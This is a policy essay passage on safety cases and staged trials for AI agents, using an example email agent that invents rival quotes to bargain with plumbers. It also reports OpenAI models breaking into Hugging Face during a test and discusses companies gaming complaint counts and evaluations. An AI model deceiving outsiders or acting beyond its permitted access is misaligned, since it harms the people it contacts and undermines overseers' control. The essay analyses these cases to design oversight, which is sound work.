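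A safety case has to be about a stated use. A driverless taxi has a stated use, but an agent that "runs errands" could be doing anything from ordering milk to contesting a will. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes assessing an agent on one workflow at a time, together with the people who supervise it, to produce a profile of its reliability, its cost, the supervision it needs and the remaining risk. A company could write a convincing safety case for an agent that asks tradespeople for quotes, but would need another before letting the agent bargain. As with driverless cars, somebody outside the company should be able to reject the case.

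### Limits on what the agent may do

Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the operational design domain from driving to AI in general. For an agent, the domain would consist of the tools and sites it may use, the people it may deal with and the money it may spend. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues for dividing permissions by task, so that permission to summarise messages does not include permission to send them.

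This safeguard carries over well because software can enforce many of the limits. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that Gemini's users can set a hard spending cap and that its calls to businesses are unavailable in five states. Limits on what an agent may claim are harder to enforce, because a filter cannot tell from an email alone whether a rival quote exists. The company could let the agent mention a rival quote only if it can attach one from the subscriber's mailbox, which software can check.

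A driverless car that leaves the conditions it was designed for should bring itself to a safe stop. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes that agents similarly fall back to a restricted plan or hand over to a person. An email agent could stop writing and pass the conversation to the subscriber. Stopping is less safe when an agent rebooking a ticket has cancelled the old one but not yet bought the new one.

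### Someone to take over

A user who confirms the agent's actions is the closest equivalent to a safety driver. But a safety driver is trained, works for the company and risks being in the crash, whereas the subscriber is untrained, soon tires of approving requests, and saves $80 if the bluff works. Shi and DiFranzo recommend concentrating checks on actions that are hard to reverse, uncertain or likely to affect other people. The subscriber would then see fewer prompts but would still have a financial interest in the outcome.

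A paid supervisor is a closer match. When Google makes automated calls to confirm a business's details, a live supervisor monitors them. At one minute per outsider, supervising the half a million outsiders in the plumber trial would take about 8,300 hours, or a month's work for 52 people. A full release would need 5,200 people. Supervisors are therefore practical in the early stages, and later the company could have them check a random sample.

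### Incident reports and restrictions

A car crash leaves a damaged car and often an injured person or a police report, so a company that hides one takes a risk. A misleading email may leave evidence only in the company's logs and the plumber's inbox, so incident reports would have to come from both the company and the people its agent contacts. *Who Owns This Agent?* recounts that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had seen the attack, and OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in its test. If outsiders could report to a regulator using the code in the email, the regulator could compare their reports with the company's.

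Graded restrictions should be easier to apply to agents than to cars. A regulator could order a company to halve the number of active agents, stop them from sending email, or bring back the supervisors, and the company could comply within hours. But no regulator has that authority. Under the AI AGENT Act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could fine a provider or remove it from a register. Removal would be a severe penalty, like the permit suspensions that California's regulator hesitated to use.

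### Where the comparison with drugs and cars fails

Unlike a drug, an agent changes after its trial, with each update and each new tool. Responsibility is also more divided, because one company may build the model and another the email product, while the subscriber gives the instruction. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "many-hands problem" and adds that risks often emerge when an agent enters a new setting or gains new abilities. Mollen points out that an organisation testing a model it only rents can stop using it but cannot fix it.

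California's regulator controls access to every public road in the state, but an agent in California can write to a plumber in Ontario, and no single authority can stop the message at the border. All copies of an agent may also make the same mistake on the same day, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

The biggest difference is that the harms from agents are scattered. Each plumber sees only one odd customer, so only the company could see the pattern. Some harms may not appear in a small trial. Search Engine Journal raised the concern that Google's price enquiries would push local merchants to quote low on the phone and charge more when the customer arrived. Tradespeople have little reason to change their prices for a rare caller, so a 1% trial could look harmless even if a full release would make quotes less honest everywhere.

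Other differences make agents easier to oversee. The company has a written record of every message and can try a new version on old conversations. It can also pause all the agents at once, whereas a drug maker can't stop people from taking pills they already have at home.

### Which safeguards could companies game?

Complaint counts are the easiest to manipulate, because a company can reduce them by hiding the complaint form. It can also classify a harm as minor, describe a trial as maintenance, or split one large trial into ten that each fall below a threshold. Spending caps and labels are harder to fake, because outsiders such as a bank or a plumber can check them.

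Test scores can mislead even when nobody cheats. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a study in which new instructions cut a medical AI's unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI judge, but by 13.1 points according to a judge from a different model family. Correct diagnoses also fell, by 2 to 58 points depending on the model. The paper recommends comparing versions on sealed cases, using independent assessors who don't know which version they are judging. Once developers use the results to guide revisions, the cases are no longer an independent test.

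Fixing the questions in advance also helps. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) listed the questions its later versions would answer, including unfavourable ones, before the launch of a Chinese national system for identifying agents. The system's operators then can't quietly choose the most flattering results, though some of the figures are government data that they may not publish.

### A staged trial for the plumber example

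The design below combines these safeguards. It is an inference from the evidence, not a published proposal, and its thresholds are illustrative. Each subscriber's agent contacts ten outsiders a month, as before, and each stage after the panel lasts a month.

| Stage | Subscribers | Outsiders contacted | Highest rate of serious harm still plausible after a clean stage | Who approves the next stage |
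|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | 300 volunteers | 0 | Unknown | Outside board |
| Paid panel | None | 500 tradespeople who agreed | 1 in 167 | Outside board |
| First volunteers | 500 | 5,000 | 1 in 1,670 | Outside board |
| More volunteers | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 16,700 | Outside board and regulator |
| Random 1% | 50,000 | 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 | Regulator |
| Random 10% | 500,000 | 5 million | 1 in 1.67 million | Regulator |
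| Full release | 5 million | 50 million a month | | |

The rates are 95% upper bounds from the rule of three, which is also why each stage after the panel is ten times the size of the one before. After a stage with no observed serious harm to outsiders, the next could be expected to seriously harm up to 30 of them, compared with up to 300 if the test jumped from 1% of subscribers to everyone.

In the drafts stage, the agent writes emails for real errands but sends none. With the volunteers' consent, the board's assessors check 3,000 drafts against the volunteers' mailboxes for invented offers. They would probably catch the bluffing before it cost any plumber money. From the panel stage onwards, the agent states in every first email that an AI is writing as part of a trial, and includes a reference code and a link to refuse. A plumber who refuses deals with the subscriber directly. The volunteers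 approve each message, and paid supervisors also check it. In the random stages, subscribers get a notice and can opt out, and supervisors check only a sample of messages.

The board sets the rules for stopping before the trial starts:

- One serious harm, such as a loss above $500, a threat or a leak of private information, pauses every agent until the board has reviewed it.
- Assessors read 3,000 random conversations at each stage, or all of them on the panel. One invented offer sends the trial back a stage.
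- The board pays 400 random recipients $20 each to answer a short survey. If more than 10% object to how the agent treated them, the trial does not grow.
- A new underlying model, or a new power such as phoning people, restarts the current stage.

The company can stop the trial at any time, but it needs approval from the board or the regulator to expand it. The company measures what plumbers charge for jobs with and without the agent, and publishes the difference.

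If assessors find no invented offers in 3,000 conversations, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, up to 500 people would receive an invented offer in the 1% stage. The check can therefore catch frequent invented offers but may miss rare ones.

The bounds for serious harm are also optimistic because they treat every outsider as a separate trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns against applying statistical bounds for independent observations to an agent's linked actions. If one bad instruction harms all ten people a subscriber's agent contacts, the 1% stage has only 50,000 independent trials. In the next stage, 30 agents could then harm 300 people. The panel provides even weaker evidence because its members expect an AI.

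### Published proposals

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes certificates that state the most autonomy an agent may have. A third party would issue them after reviewing the developer's case, and the developer would have to renew them when the agent changed. The plumber's agent might need a certificate to haggle without supervision, but an agent can also bluff with its user's approval, so limiting autonomy solves only part of the problem.

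*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests a counterpart to occupational licensing, with special training for agents that work in fields such as law or finance. This would probably not cover an agent that negotiates over a leaking pipe.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a plan by Kevin Werbach that would do more for the plumber. The plan would register agents in tiers, as company law does with businesses, and provide for a bond and a way to settle disputes. The plumber could then bring a claim and be paid from the bond, although only after the harm. The AI AGENT Act would also require registration, and would add auditable records and a duty to avoid foreseeable harm. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill has no rule for who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. The bill was before a Senate committee when the firm wrote.

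Two proposals deal more directly with trials. Mollen suggests that governments could grant access to public space only under conditions like those in Article 60 of the EU's AI Act, but warns that these would demand a lot of both researchers and authorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents that depend on the agent's autonomy, its abilities and the sensitivity of its field.

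AI companies have made proposals too. OpenAI published a framework for governing the most advanced AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's framework gives much more detail on overriding other laws than on the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the framework depends on.

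### The case against prior review

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues against government approval of AI models on the grounds that a drug has fixed properties and measurable risks, while a model faces nearly endless situations. Lyons adds that if developers cannot predict their own models' failures, a government certificate would mostly create a false sense of security. This is a strong objection to certifying an agent as safe, but a weaker one to a staged trial, which limits how many people an unpredictable failure can reach.

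Lyons also argues that large companies can afford the cost of approval more easily than start-ups. The staged trial partly avoids this problem because its requirements depend on how many outsiders an agent contacts. A start-up with 500 users would never reach the stage that involves the regulator. But it would still need a board, a panel and assessors, which might cost more than the product earns. Exempting small companies altogether is also risky. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that laws limited to large developers may miss capable agents from smaller ones.

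The trial's length, about five months, is also a drawback. If an honest agent saved each subscriber an hour a month, subscribers would lose up to 5 million hours for every month the full release was delayed. That is a good reason to shorten the trial for agents that only read or only contact people who have agreed.

Reviewers may also lack expertise, and a new regulator would be slow to set up. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) estimates that creating a new US agency could take years, and that its licensing criteria would normally have to go through public comment and could not be arbitrary. By the time a rule about email agents took effect, companies might be selling something different. Outside boards could start sooner, but companies would pay them, and a board that often refused approval might lose clients.

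Lyons prefers to rely on companies' concern for their reputations and on lawsuits, which show case by case what causes harm. As an example of self-restraint, Lyons cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public for the time being. The record since then is mixed, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face three months later.

People can sue without waiting for permission, and some lawsuits have already been filed over unwanted AI calls. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls*, reported one over calls to a man who did not want to sell his car. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) outlines two legal theories that might help the plumber. Under product liability, a developer could owe damages for a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, a court could make the company give up profits it made unfairly at other people's expense. The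 paper adds that courts have no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents.

The plumber would have trouble using either theory. Few people would hire a lawyer over $80, and the plumber doesn't know there is anyone to sue except a customer. Ten thousand plumbers could claim $800,000 together, and they never accepted terms of service that might stop them from suing as a group, but they would first have to find each other. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that opaque systems and long chains of companies make it hard to prove who caused a harm.

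Insurance does not remove the need for clear liability. An insurer might offer lower premiums in return for safer agents, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can influence a company only as far as the law makes it liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance can make companies careless unless their liability depends on how well they control their agents.

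Lawsuits therefore depend on some of the same safeguards as prior review. *AI Agents and the Law* suggests that courts may hold developers liable if they hide an agent's existence or whom it works for. A duty to label the agent's emails and keep its logs would give plumbers the evidence they need to sue, even if the trial needed no approval.
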